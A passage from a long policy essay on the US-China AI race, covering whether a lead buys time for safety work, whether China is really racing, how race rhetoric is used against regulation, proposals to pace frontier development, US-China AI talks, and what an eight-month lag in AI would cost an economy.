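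### Time to make AI safe

The last argument is that a country with a comfortable lead can give up some of it to develop AI more carefully. If China were level with the United States, American companies might skip safety tests to release their models first, and Congress might hesitate to regulate them. Amodei calls the lead a "buffer" that democracies can "spend" on building AI more carefully, and he hopes that chip controls will delay autocracies by a few years. In its paper, Anthropic aims for a lead of 12 to 24 months. Aschenbrenner thought that "every month of lead" would matter. According to Sebastien Laye's Washington Examiner column, *The world-shattering effects of the US-China AI race*, Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, believes that only a clear American lead will make the future safe.

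The leader can use its buffer only once. Suppose it is 12 months ahead and then works at half speed while its rival continues at full speed. The rival will draw level after 24 months, in which time the leader will have done 12 months' worth of development. The leader gains 12 extra months for safety work, the same as if it had stopped for a year. That time is useful only if more careful development reduces the danger. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that it does, because the risks depend heavily on how developers train, inspect and restrict their models.

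The leader must also choose to slow down, but American companies are racing one another as well as China. Amodei wants a common legal framework to restrain them. In September 2026, while the United States was still ahead, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI was improving too fast for risk prevention to keep up. The lead had evidently not made the companies cautious.

Pursuing a lead could also create the danger it is meant to reduce. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials who dread falling behind might accept a 10% or greater chance of losing control of AI. They contrast this with the Manhattan Project, where the physicist Arthur Compton would tolerate no more than a three-in-a-million chance that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. Rendall and colleagues likewise predict that a race would lower safety standards. They do not think China is yet set on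 racing to superintelligence, and they worry that American policy could provoke it into doing so.

Supporters of a lead disagree about what it would do for diplomacy. Anthropic believes Beijing will be more willing to discuss AI safety if the United States is far ahead, while Laye thinks hopes of direct cooperation have so far been an illusion. Chip controls may also make talks harder. Amodei's September essay called for a slowdown but also demanded that Washington stop selling China powerful chips and chipmaking equipment. Beijing dismissed the plan as a Cold War script, as Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*.

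Nobody knows how large the buffer would have to be. Benchmarks can roughly measure the gap in months between two existing models, but not how long it would take to make a much more powerful one safe. Anthropic's 12 to 24 months is therefore a policy goal, and might be more than enough or far too little. The systems that would need the most care are also the ones that might give a decisive advantage. Bauschard asks why anyone should assume that the United States will still control AI if it becomes powerful enough to outweigh factories, energy and alliances.

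## The view that the race framing misleads

Some researchers think China is not trying to win the contest Americans describe, although both cases for leading assume it is. They also argue that American companies profit from the story of a race, that politicians use it to block regulation, and that it could provoke China into racing. Each claim could be true without the others. For example, a company may profit from warning of a race that is real.

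### What China is trying to do

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk and governance at the University of Cambridge, concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted by Rendall and colleagues). In The Wire China in 2025, he and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, argued that Beijing does want companies to adopt AI, so that the economy depends less on cheap exports. They saw no sign of a major state investment in a Chinese Manhattan Project, and wrote that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was imminent and thought current methods probably could not reach it.

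Official plans mostly fit this account. Transformer reports that the AI+ Initiative, the government's main plan for spreading AI through industry, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 does say that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". But the Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", so the goal may be less ambitious than it sounds in English. The government has also made no concerted attempt to pool the country's compute, which a state project to build AGI by American methods would require.

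Chinese developers have less money to spend on AGI than American ones. Zhipu raised about $2 billion from its funding rounds and stock market listing, while Microsoft alone put $13 billion into OpenAI. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that spreading AI through industry suits China's strengths, including its factories and plentiful industrial data. Some leading Chinese scientists also doubt that larger language models will lead to AGI. Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, thinks AGI must be able to act in the physical world.

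Some of the evidence against this view comes from Chinese companies. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) lists Alibaba among the established companies that now aim explicitly for superintelligence. Chinese leaders also talk about AI as a contest. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, reports that Xi Jinping called AI "a strategic technology" in April 2025 and urged officials to master high-end chips. The computer scientist Gao Wen, writing in the Communist Party's newspaper, described AI as the "strategic commanding height for competition among major powers". Abiri opposes the American race argument but thinks Party leaders make a race argument too.

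State investment is another reason for doubt. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke acknowledge that Beijing has adopted policies to give companies more compute and data. Officials may intend the new data centres for ordinary business use, but developers could also train frontier models in them. The scale of Chinese spending is disputed. Alexandr Wang told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times more on AI than the United States, while his company, Scale AI, was winning Pentagon contracts. Abiri, by contrast, cites private investment of $109 billion in the United States and $9.3 billion in China in 2024, but these figures leave out the state spending at issue.

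China's intentions may also matter less than what its models can do. A model trained to write business software may be good at breaking into it, whether or not its developer cares about AGI. China's intentions can also change, and Abiri notes that outsiders have to infer them from public statements and revisions to the country's rules. In a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, even Ó hÉigeartaigh thinks it plausible that AI will at some point let the leading country keep its advantage indefinitely. A country could reach that point even if it hadn't been trying to win a race.

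The public evidence therefore supports a narrower conclusion than Ó hÉigeartaigh's. As of spring 2026, it showed ambitious companies and a government eager for better chips, but no crash programme to build superintelligence. That undermines the argument that the United States needs such a programme because China has one, but it does little to address the fear that a Chinese model will be good at hacking.

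### Who profits from the story

According to Transformer, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project", and that his company needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". In January 2025, the day after he attended Trump's inauguration, Wang made a similar appeal in a full-page newspaper advertisement headed "America Must Win the AI War". His company, Scale AI, had urged the Pentagon to spend more on AI to counter China, as had Palantir, which sells AI software to armed forces. Scale AI received a $249 million defence deal in 2022, and Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion.

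Technology companies and their investors also cited competition with China to fight regulation. In 2024, California considered a bill, SB 1047, that would have made developers test their most powerful models for safety before releasing them. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The following year, a group funded by Meta ran advertisements about the race on television and Facebook. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, then launched a political fund that raised more than $100 million, partly to oppose policies that they said would help China gain superiority in AI.

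Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied six Senate hearings on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024. Most of the 21 people who testified represented technology companies. She found that participants dismissed other approaches to governing AI as anything from infeasible to anti-American.

This history is a good reason to check what companies say about China, but it cannot show that they are wrong. The companies also disagree about policy. Anthropic wants tighter chip controls because of the race, while Nvidia says America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world". Because the race argument can support either policy, it gives a legislator little help in choosing between them.

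Transformer's history draws on a paper that its writer co-wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh, so the history is not independent support for his view. Transformer also discloses that its main funder has close links with Anthropic and paid for research at two of the think tanks that appear to have shaped Biden's China policy.

### The race as an argument against rules

Senator Ted Cruz said in 2025 that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation" rather than burden developers with European-style regulations. That May, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI, but it never became law. An article on the legal site Lawfare quotes advertisements for the moratorium containing the line "we can't let China get the upper hand".

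Abiri calls this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice". Its supporters believe that each extra month of speed adds more to national security than oversight would, so a country should win first and make rules later. Abiri argues that they need three assumptions:

1. A burst of speed will produce a lead that lasts.
2. Safety rules slow developers enough to affect the race.
3. Reaching the frontier first makes a country safer, even after counting the dangers of hasty development.

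He rejects all three. He answers the first with results from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025, although the United States had about ten times as much computing infrastructure. Those results are old and measure the gap in scores rather than in months, but CAISI's eight-month estimate also suggests a short lead. Individual companies also struggle to stay ahead. The top model among users of the coding tool Cursor changed nearly every month in 2025, according to Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*.

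On the second assumption, Abiri argues that clear rules can speed up innovation because companies know what the law requires. He writes that environmental standards "created Tesla and BYD" rather than killing the car industry. The comparison is loose, because emissions standards encouraged companies to build a different kind of car, whereas a safety test adds a step to building the same AI model.

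Abiri argues that the third assumption is wrong because a lack of rules would leave Americans more exposed to biological weapons, hacking and mass disinformation, and eventually to uncontrollable AI, even if the United States led the race.

Abiri's evidence about short leads can support either side. He concludes that a few months' advantage is not worth lasting danger. A supporter of the race could reply that when the lead is only a few months, even a modest delay could lose it. The two sides then disagree about how much those months are worth, and Abiri acknowledges that accepting that danger might be rational if a year of superiority brought decisive benefits.

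Chinese companies face rules too. In July 2023 Beijing dropped a plan to license all generative AI services in advance, partly because it wanted the industry to grow. It still required companies to register their algorithms, undergo security assessments and respect "core socialist values". So a new American safety rule would not leave American companies competing with unregulated rivals, although censorship requirements do little to prevent the accidents that worry safety researchers.

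### How talk of a race could start one

Rendall and colleagues fear that the story of an AI race could set off what political scientists call a security dilemma, in which each country makes itself less safe by trying to protect itself. Even if China has no plan to race to superintelligence, its leaders may speed up as a precaution when they hear Washington promise to achieve global dominance. American officials would then see the evidence of Chinese ambition that they had expected, and speed up in turn.

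Some critics of the race framing doubt that a full race has begun, since neither country has adopted the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. The United States has even loosened its chip controls several times, for example by allowing Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. If a race did begin, these critics warn that the United States might lose it, that it might lead to war, or that people might lose control of the AI. A race would also make a crisis over Taiwan more dangerous, because so many advanced chips come from there. Governments might also let AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, for fear of acting too slowly.

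Competition also lets the least cautious developer decide whether a dangerous system gets built, a problem known as the "unilateralist's curse". Suppose five developers could each build the same dangerous system, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one builds it is about 41%.

There is little direct evidence that American rhetoric has changed Chinese policy. Samm Sacks, a researcher who studies Chinese technology policy, was at a conference in Shanghai when the White House released its Action Plan in July 2025. She told Transformer that a Chinese participant had complained that the plan's opening line, about the race for global dominance, made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is only one remark, but it describes the mechanism Rendall and his co-authors have in mind.

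The critics' account of China also counts against this fear. Americans have talked about an AI race since 2017, yet the critics say Beijing had still not started a race to AGI in early 2026. Talk alone may therefore do little to provoke China, though an actual American crash programme would probably do more. In The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, Paul Triolo puts more weight on Washington's actions than on its words, warning that its aggressive efforts to slow Chinese developers risk conflict and undermine work on a global safety framework.

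### Whether safety rules would hand China the lead

In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Scott Alexander of the blog Astral Codex Ten accepts for the sake of argument that there is a race and tries to calculate what safety rules would cost. Using figures from late 2025, he puts America's compute at ten times China's. He considers laws such as California's SB 53, which require the largest developers to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers and test whether their models could help cause mass casualties.

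Alexander put the annual budgets of METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that run similar tests, at $5 million and $15 million. He allowed $25 million for a large company to do the same work. He expected OpenAI's next major model to cost at least $25 billion to train, so testing would add about 0.1%. People at AI companies told him that delays and complexity would raise the cost further, and suggested 1%. He added another 1% for the rules that campaigners might want next, such as outside audits. If training costs 2% more, a tenfold advantage in compute becomes a 9.8-fold advantage.

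Alexander equated the tenfold advantage with a lead of one to two years. If each tenfold increase takes equally long, a 2% rise in cost shortens that lead by three to six days. He also considered that he might be wrong by a factor of ten, and that ten such rules might accumulate. Training would then cost about twice as much. The compute advantage would still be fivefold, but the lead would shrink by roughly four to seven months.

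Alexander thought chip sales mattered far more. He cited projections by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that the United States would add 31 times as much compute as China in 2026 if nobody smuggled chips, and ten times as much if smuggling continued. Allowing Nvidia to sell China advanced chips directly could cut the ratio to about two. He therefore found it strange that Sacks, Trump's former adviser, opposed safety rules in the name of the race while working to relax export controls. Alexander also thought some safety rules would help America compete, since making a data centre hard for an AI to escape also helps keep Chinese spies out.

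Alexander was more worried about laws that discourage schools, hospitals and small businesses from using AI, because China hopes to make up for weaker models by applying them more widely. His example was a Colorado law requiring yearly checks for discrimination.

His estimate covers tests and paperwork, so it is of little use for judging pacing, which would slow development on purpose. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed Amodei's September call for a slowdown.

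In November, in the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed a law that would require the leading developers to assess risks, submit to outside testing and let evaluators work inside their companies. The government could block dangerous training runs, and developers might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still opposes a general pause. In 2023, Abiri recounts, Amodei told senators that pausing American development would hand power to "adversaries who do not share our values".

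A wait of 60 to 90 days would give up much more time than the few days implied by Alexander's estimate. If China is eight months behind and keeps its pace, one wait would use up between a quarter and just over a third of the American lead, and three or four waits would use up nearly all of it. The loss could be smaller, because developers could do other useful work while they waited and Chinese progress may depend partly on distilling American models.

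Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", which means companies shaping regulation for their own benefit, often by burdening smaller competitors. Transformer makes a similar complaint about the companies that oppose regulation, so each side accuses the other of using fear to win favourable policies. Large companies can afford evaluators more easily than small ones. But a power to block dangerous training, or a wait between models, would restrict the companies at the frontier most, including Amodei's own.

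### What Beijing wants, and the talks with Washington

Slowing down would endanger the American lead less if China slowed down too. Even Pause AI, which Alexander describes as the most extreme of the groups campaigning for a halt, mainly wants a treaty that includes China. Rendall and colleagues see verification as a central problem, because each government would have to let the other monitor its AI development. They think joint safety research might succeed even if a treaty fails.

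Chinese officials do express concern about AI, but often about different dangers. In September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, warned that hostile forces could use AI to threaten China's political and ideological security, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). He named Claude and GPT as examples of models that could help people find and exploit software flaws, a danger American officials also fear from Chinese models.

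Some Chinese experts distrust how Americans describe AI risks. An analysis from Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues that assessing these risks has become "strategic gamesmanship". It says Americans present their own technology companies as essential partners in controlling the danger by concentrating on existential risks from frontier models. China prefers to describe AI safety as a "global public good" that no small group of countries should control. This principle also serves China's interest in having more say over the rules. According to The Wire China, the international network of AI safety institutes had left out Chinese institutions.

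In spring 2026 Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other country "set the global standard". But at a summit in Beijing that May, the US and China agreed to start new talks on AI safety. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reported that former American officials thought the talks would give Washington valuable information about China's progress and vulnerabilities. On that view, the talks would help the US compete with China as well as reduce risk.

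China's Commerce Ministry announced on 24 September that the two countries had held their first dialogue on AI during trade negotiations in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that during Xi's state visit that week, the governments agreed to hold another round in November and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

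In a speech on the 10th, Bessent set out the plans for the November round in Shenzhen. He expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out. The measures Bessent described would not require either country to slow down. They might help prevent a misunderstanding after an accident, but an American company that paused to make its models safer would still have no assurance that its Chinese competitors would pause too.

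## How much an economy loses by being months behind

A pause, or a wait between models, would shorten the American lead by some months. The economic value of those months depends mostly on how fast AI makes economies grow and whether the country behind can use the leader's models. People who expect an economic catastrophe fear a growth gap that compounds, profits that go to Chinese companies, or a crash in American markets. Economists have studied versions of all three, and investors have reacted to two Chinese releases that came close to the best American models.

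### The cost of a fixed lag

Suppose that AI adds *g* to a country's yearly growth, compounding continuously, and that a second country follows the same path *L* years later. After *t* years, AI has multiplied the leader's income by e^(gt) and the follower's by e^(g(t − L)). Dividing the second figure by the first leaves e^(−gL), so the follower's income falls short of the leader's by

1 − e^(−gL).

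The percentage gap does not depend on the number of years, *t*, so a follower with a fixed lag is no further behind after twenty years than after two.

CAISI estimated that DeepSeek was about eight months, or two-thirds of a year, behind in April 2026. If AI adds 1.5 percentage points a year to growth, *gL* is 0.01 and the shortfall is about 1% of GDP. American GDP is roughly $34 trillion, so if the United States were that far behind, it would forgo about $340 billion a year, or about what six months of ordinary growth adds.

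If AI adds 30% a year, the same eight months produce a shortfall of about 18%. With that advantage, the leader could outspend the follower on almost anything. The follower would still be growing richer faster than any large economy ever has, and if the two had started level, it would be as rich as the leader was eight months earlier.

The gap widens only if the lag lengthens or growth keeps accelerating. If the lag started at eight months and lengthened by three months every year, it would reach 38 months after a decade. Over that decade, the shortfall would rise from 1% to about 5% with AI adding 1.5% a year, or from 18% to 61% with AI adding 30%. Prasad and Welch's warning of an exponentially increasing gap in GDP therefore depends on a lengthening lag or accelerating growth. Whether the lag will lengthen depends largely on whether AI speeds up its own development.

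In some forecasts, AI raises GDP once rather than permanently speeding up growth, so the gap in output eventually closes. If AI raised output by 7% over ten years and then had no further effect, a follower eight months behind would reach the full 7% eight months after the leader.

The formula also assumes that each country uses only its own models. But Airbnb already runs its customer service on a Chinese model, and if the best model in the world were Chinese and open-weight, American companies could download it soon after its release, so the US might not lag at all. Access to closed models is less dependable. *Markets may have just experienced their second DeepSeek shock* (Gordon, 2026) recounts how, in June 2026, US officials briefly disrupted access to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models for some users abroad and for foreign nationals. Beijing could do the same to Americans using a closed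 Chinese model.

### How fast AI might make an economy grow

So far, AI has added little to American productivity. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, by Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), found that most companies were using AI lightly or not at all, and that the recent rise in productivity growth probably came from causes that predate generative AI. If *g* is still close to zero, so is the cost of an eight-month lag. But the economists also think AI will probably have large and lasting effects on productivity, which a lag would delay.

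MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* explains that Daron Acemoglu's forecast and a much higher one by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel come from the same formula with different inputs. The main inputs are the share of the economy's tasks that AI can do profitably and the saving on each. Acemoglu expects AI to add about 0.07 percentage points to annual productivity growth, because he thinks most of the tasks exposed to AI are of low value or hard to automate reliably. Aghion and Bunel expect 0.5 to 1.3 points. An eight-month lag would cost 0.05% of income on Acemoglu's forecast and up to 0.9% on Aghion and Bunel's.

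In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, the general public and forecasters with strong records. The median member of each group expected the American economy to grow by 2.5% a year. In a scenario where, by 2030, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks and compresses years of research into months or days, economists predicted growth of 3.5% a year by 2050, about twice the usual long-run forecast of 1.7%. Experts disagreed mostly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, rather than how soon it would arrive, so better AI may not bring economists much closer to agreement.

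People at AI companies often expect far more. *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (Moll and Imas, 2026) cites Amodei's suggestion of 10% to 15% a year, Aschenbrenner's of 30% or more, and advice from the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas to plan for the economy to double, perhaps repeatedly, in the 2030s. Moll and Imas agree that an explosion in AI capabilities is already under way, but they consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and think 4% to 5% is a more reasonable baseline. Even 4.7% growth would make a country twice as rich in 15 years. They have also bet that American growth per person will stay below 15% in every year through 2033.

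Moll and Imas accept that explosive growth is possible in theory. Normally, each extra machine adds less than the one before, because there are only so many workers to operate them. If machines can do the workers' jobs too, that limit disappears, and an economy can use its output to build more machines, which produce still more. For this to happen soon, they argue, companies would have to automate quickly across the whole economy and find buyers for what they made. AI would also have to automate research, without AI-driven cyberattacks destroying much of the gain. Finally, people would have to keep spending heavily on what machines produce. If software became almost free, families might spend the savings on land or on care from other people, and growth would then depend on things that AI cannot multiply.

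The table shows how much an economy would lose by staying eight months behind, under several forecasts. For forecasts of total growth, it counts only growth above 2% a year, roughly the current rate.

| Forecast | Growth that AI adds each year | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, cited by the Council of Economic Advisers | about 0.1 points | 0.1% |
| Goldman Sachs, cited by the Council | about 0.7 points | 0.5% |
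| Economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues, if AI advances rapidly | about 1.5 points | 1% |
| Baseline suggested by Moll and Imas | 2 to 3 points | 1% to 2% |
| Amodei | 8 to 13 points | 5% to 8% |
| An economy that doubles every year | about 98 points | 36% |

Under the forecasts most economists accept, an eight-month lag would cost a country at most about 2% of its income, even if it could not use the leader's models at all. The loss would be severe only at growth rates that no large economy has ever approached.

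### Who keeps the gains from an invention

A country might keep growing and still lose the profits from selling AI to other countries. The size of those profits depends on how much of an invention's value its makers keep. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), William Nordhaus estimated that innovators kept about 2.2% of the value their innovations created between 1948 and 2001. Competitors copied the innovations, prices fell, and customers received nearly all the rest.

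Suppose AI raises world output by 7%, as Goldman Sachs expects. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the worldwide gain would equal about 28% of American GDP. If AI developers and their suppliers kept 2.2% of that gain, in line with Nordhaus's figure, their profits would be roughly 0.6% of American GDP. Americans would lose that much if Chinese companies earned all of those profits instead of American companies.

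AI companies might keep far more of the value they create than the historical average. They depend on chips that only a few firms can make, and investors have bet on large profits. If they kept ten times Nordhaus's share, the prize would be about 6% of American GDP. But Chinese developers who publish their weights and charge low prices make such a large share less likely, because they leave more of the value with customers, including American ones.

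Paul Krugman criticized the wider idea of national economic contests in *Competitiveness: A Dangerous Obsession* (1994), when many Americans feared Japan as they now fear China. Unlike Coca-Cola and Pepsi, which are almost purely rivals, countries buy from and sell to each other. When one becomes more productive, it also offers the others a bigger market and cheaper goods. Krugman argued that American living standards depended overwhelmingly on American productivity, not on how it compared with other countries' productivity. He calculated that slower productivity growth at home accounted for 91% of the slowdown after 1973 in the growth of American purchasing power per hour worked. The rest came from import prices rising relative to export prices.

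Krugman conceded that countries do compete for status and power. A faster-growing rival can rise in rank without making anyone poorer. This is close to what Prasad and Welch fear.

Another Nobel laureate, Paul Samuelson, showed in *Where Ricardo and Mill Rebut and Confirm Arguments of Mainstream Economists Supporting Globalization* (2004) how a rival's progress could make Americans poorer in absolute terms. In his example, America and China can each make two goods. An American worker can make 2 units of the first or 0.5 of the second, while a Chinese worker can make only 0.05 of the first or 0.2 of the second. America is better at making both, but its advantage is greater in the first, so both countries gain when America specialises in the first good and trades it for the second from China.

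If China gets better at making the good it already exports, Americans can buy that good more cheaply. Suppose instead that Chinese workers learn to make 0.8 units of the first good, America's speciality. In both countries, making one more unit of the second good now means giving up four units of the first. Neither country has a reason to trade, so Americans lose all their gains from trade.

AI could fit this description, because the United States sells software and cloud services abroad and buys many manufactured goods. If China became good at software too, the United States might get fewer imports for its exports. Even then, Americans would be no worse off than if they had never traded with China, because their own workers would be as productive as before. They would also gain as buyers if Chinese AI were cheap.

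China's earlier boom gives some idea of how large such effects are in practice. Between 1995 and 2007, China became one of the world's largest exporters. Chang-Tai Hsieh and Ralph Ossa, in *A Global View of Productivity Growth in China* (2016), used a model of world trade to isolate the effect of China's productivity growth on other countries in those years. They found that it changed those countries' real incomes by between −0.2% and +0.2% over the whole period.

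Some people outside China became much poorer. David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson found in *The China Syndrome* (2013) that American areas whose factories competed with Chinese imports suffered higher unemployment and lower wages. A Chinese lead in AI might hurt San Francisco or Seattle in a similar way while the national average barely moved. Hsieh and Ossa also studied trade while China was catching up with known technology, so their result is less informative about a China that led in a technology nobody else had.

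### Invention and wide use

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that being first to invent matters less to national power than most people suppose. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that a country rises by spreading a general-purpose technology through its whole economy, which takes decades. General-purpose technologies, such as electricity, are ones that many industries can use and that lead to further inventions. Ding disputes a common theory that a country rises by dominating the newest industries and collecting their profits.

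Ding tests the two theories on three industrial revolutions. In the first, he credits Britain's rise less to its cotton mills than to the spread of iron machinery across many trades. In the second, Germany led the world in chemicals, but the United States was better at spreading machine tools and the manufacture of interchangeable parts, and it became the leading economy. In the third, Japan took over large parts of the electronics and chip industries in the 1980s, and many Americans expected it to overtake the United States. It never did, Ding argues, because computers spread more widely through American business.

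In his account, a broad supply of people with ordinary engineering skills made the difference. American colleges in the late nineteenth century trained large numbers of mechanical engineers who could adapt machine tools to a particular factory's needs, work that a few brilliant scientists could not have done.

For a country's income, the *L* in the lag formula is the delay until its businesses use a technology, including the time they take to adopt it. A country that is eight months behind in models but two years quicker to adopt them is effectively 16 months ahead. If AI adds 1.5% a year to income, that country would be 2% richer than the one with the better models. Adoption delays can be much longer than two years. The Council of Economic Advisers notes that much of the productivity growth of the 1990s came from technology that businesses had bought in the 1970s and 1980s.

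Beijing's emphasis on spreading AI through industry is close to the policy that Ding's theory implies. China's latest five-year plan makes robots a priority, Chan told Congress. Chinese factories were using about 2 million robots in 2024, more than five times as many as American factories, according to CSIS. But Gray and Gary also found that surveys of AI use disagree about which country is ahead, and that China's low use of cloud computing makes new software harder to roll out. Ding's theory predicts that the outcome will depend on adoption, but given this mixed evidence, it does not predict that China will win.

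It warrants caution because three revolutions are a small sample and much else was going on in each. The United States of 1900 also had a huge home market, abundant land and minerals, and millions of immigrants. Japan's stagnation after 1990 followed the collapse of a property and stock market bubble, which would have hurt the economy however widely Japanese companies used computers.

AI may also spread faster than steam or electricity did. A company that already uses a model through the internet can switch to a better one in an afternoon, whereas a factory that switched from steam to electric power often had to rearrange its whole floor to benefit. The faster businesses adopt new models, the more a lead in models matters. And if AI could do the work of the engineers who adapt technology to each workplace, a country might no longer need the wide pool of skills that Ding considers decisive.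 His argument is strongest for AI that needs people to install it, supervise it and reorganise their work around it, as most AI used in business has so far.

### What the market falls showed

The fear of a crash is easier to test, because Chinese companies have twice surprised investors with a model close to the American frontier. After the first, DeepSeek's R1, Nvidia's shares fell 17% on 27 January 2025 and the company lost $593 billion in market value, according to the financial data service Fintool. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) reports that American technology shares as a whole lost about $1 trillion.

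Investors had worried that efficient models would need fewer chips, but for the rest of that year they were wrong. The market recovered as companies kept spending on data centres, The Next Web reported. Nvidia had been worth $3.5 trillion just before the fall, and CSIS figures imply that it was worth about $4.5 trillion by the start of 2026.

The second surprise was Kimi K3, which Moonshot unveiled on 16 July 2026. The next day, the S&P 500 fell 1%, the Nasdaq composite 1.4% and Nvidia 2.2% (Newsday, 2026). The falls were larger in Asia, where Taipei's index lost 6.5%. K3 was only one of several causes. Chip shares had been under pressure for weeks because investors thought them overpriced, and the war with Iran was pushing up oil prices.

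July as a whole was much worse than that day. *Wall Street's favorite bet comes undone as chips whipsaw market* (Vlastelica, 2026) reported that an index of 30 large chipmakers fell 21% in July, its worst month since the 2008 financial crisis, and that its members lost $2.2 trillion of market value. Vlastelica attributed much of the turbulence to doubts about how long technology companies would keep spending so heavily, and mentioned cheap open models as an additional worry. At its lowest, the index was 29% below its June record. Strong earnings then brought buyers back. *Semiconductor Stocks Rebound to Lead Stock Recovery* (White, 2026) reported that a large fund of chip shares rose 14% in four trading days, though this was only a partial recovery.

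Investors do not seem to have moved money from America to China. Shanghai's market fell 3% on 17 July, according to Newsday, and Gordon reported that Z.ai, one of Moonshot's Chinese competitors, lost almost 30%. A cheap and nearly equal model threatens AI sellers in both countries, and possibly chip sellers too. Shares in Nvidia and Broadcom, two of the main American designers of AI chips, still ended July higher than they began it. Since neither R1 nor K3 gave China a clear lead, nobody has yet seen how markets would respond to one. But near-parity did not cause a recession. The American economy grew at an annual rate of 3.4% in the quarter that included the July sell-off.

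A country also loses much less than its shareholders do. Shares are a claim on profits for decades to come, so the $593 billion fall in Nvidia's market value did not mean $593 billion less output. Using Bivens's figure of two cents less spending for each dollar of lost wealth, the DeepSeek fall would have reduced household spending by about $12 billion, or 0.04% of GDP. The $2.2 trillion lost in July 2026 would have reduced it by $44 billion, or 0.13%. Even that overstates the American loss, because the index includes foreign companies such as Taiwan's TSMC, the largest maker of advanced chips, which accounted for more than $380 billion of the fall.

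Lower profits for a seller can also mean lower costs for a buyer. Moonshot charges $15 for a million tokens (short pieces of text) of output from K3, while Anthropic charges $50 for the same amount from Fable 5. Suppose an American company needs a billion tokens of output a year and switches from Fable 5 to K3, which does the job equally well. Anthropic loses $50,000 in sales, the customer saves $35,000 and Moonshot receives $15,000. The United States loses at most the $15,000 that goes abroad. It may gain, because Anthropic no longer spends money on chips and electricity to serve that customer.

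In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), Jason Furman, who chaired the Council of Economic Advisers under President Obama, estimates what would happen if the whole boom went into reverse. He used a Federal Reserve model of the American economy and entered the spending on data centres and their equipment above its earlier trend, which had reached 1.3% of GDP by the third quarter of 2026. He assumed that three-quarters of this extra spending went on imports. He found that the building boom alone had raised GDP by about 0.3%, and that adding the rise in AI share prices brought the total to 0.6%.

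The model predicts that if the boom ended and the share gains disappeared, growth would be about half a percentage point lower the following year and a quarter of a point lower the year after. Furman describes this as "nothing resembling a recession". The economy has some protection because the boom has held back other activity. For example, the Federal Reserve has to keep interest rates higher while AI spending is strong, which discourages home building. If AI spending collapsed, rates could fall.

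This is hard to reconcile with the more alarming figures. Furman himself calculated in September 2025 that American GDP, excluding data centre equipment and software, grew at an annual rate of only 0.1% in the first half of that year, a figure that CSIS repeats. But that calculation removes the investment while still subtracting the imports that went with it. It also doesn't show how much the economy would have grown without the boom, when the money and workers could have gone to other uses.

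Furman cautions that his result comes from a single model, which treats a crash as a boom in reverse. Real crashes can be worse because investors and companies have borrowed. In July 2026 Aschenbrenner's hedge fund, Situational Awareness, had to sell billions of dollars of technology shares to satisfy its lenders, according to Vlastelica. If enough investors had to sell at the same time, or if lenders to data centres failed, the damage could exceed anything in Furman's simulation. This risk would be a reason to watch the AI industry's debt even if China were not catching up.

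### Growth that does not spread

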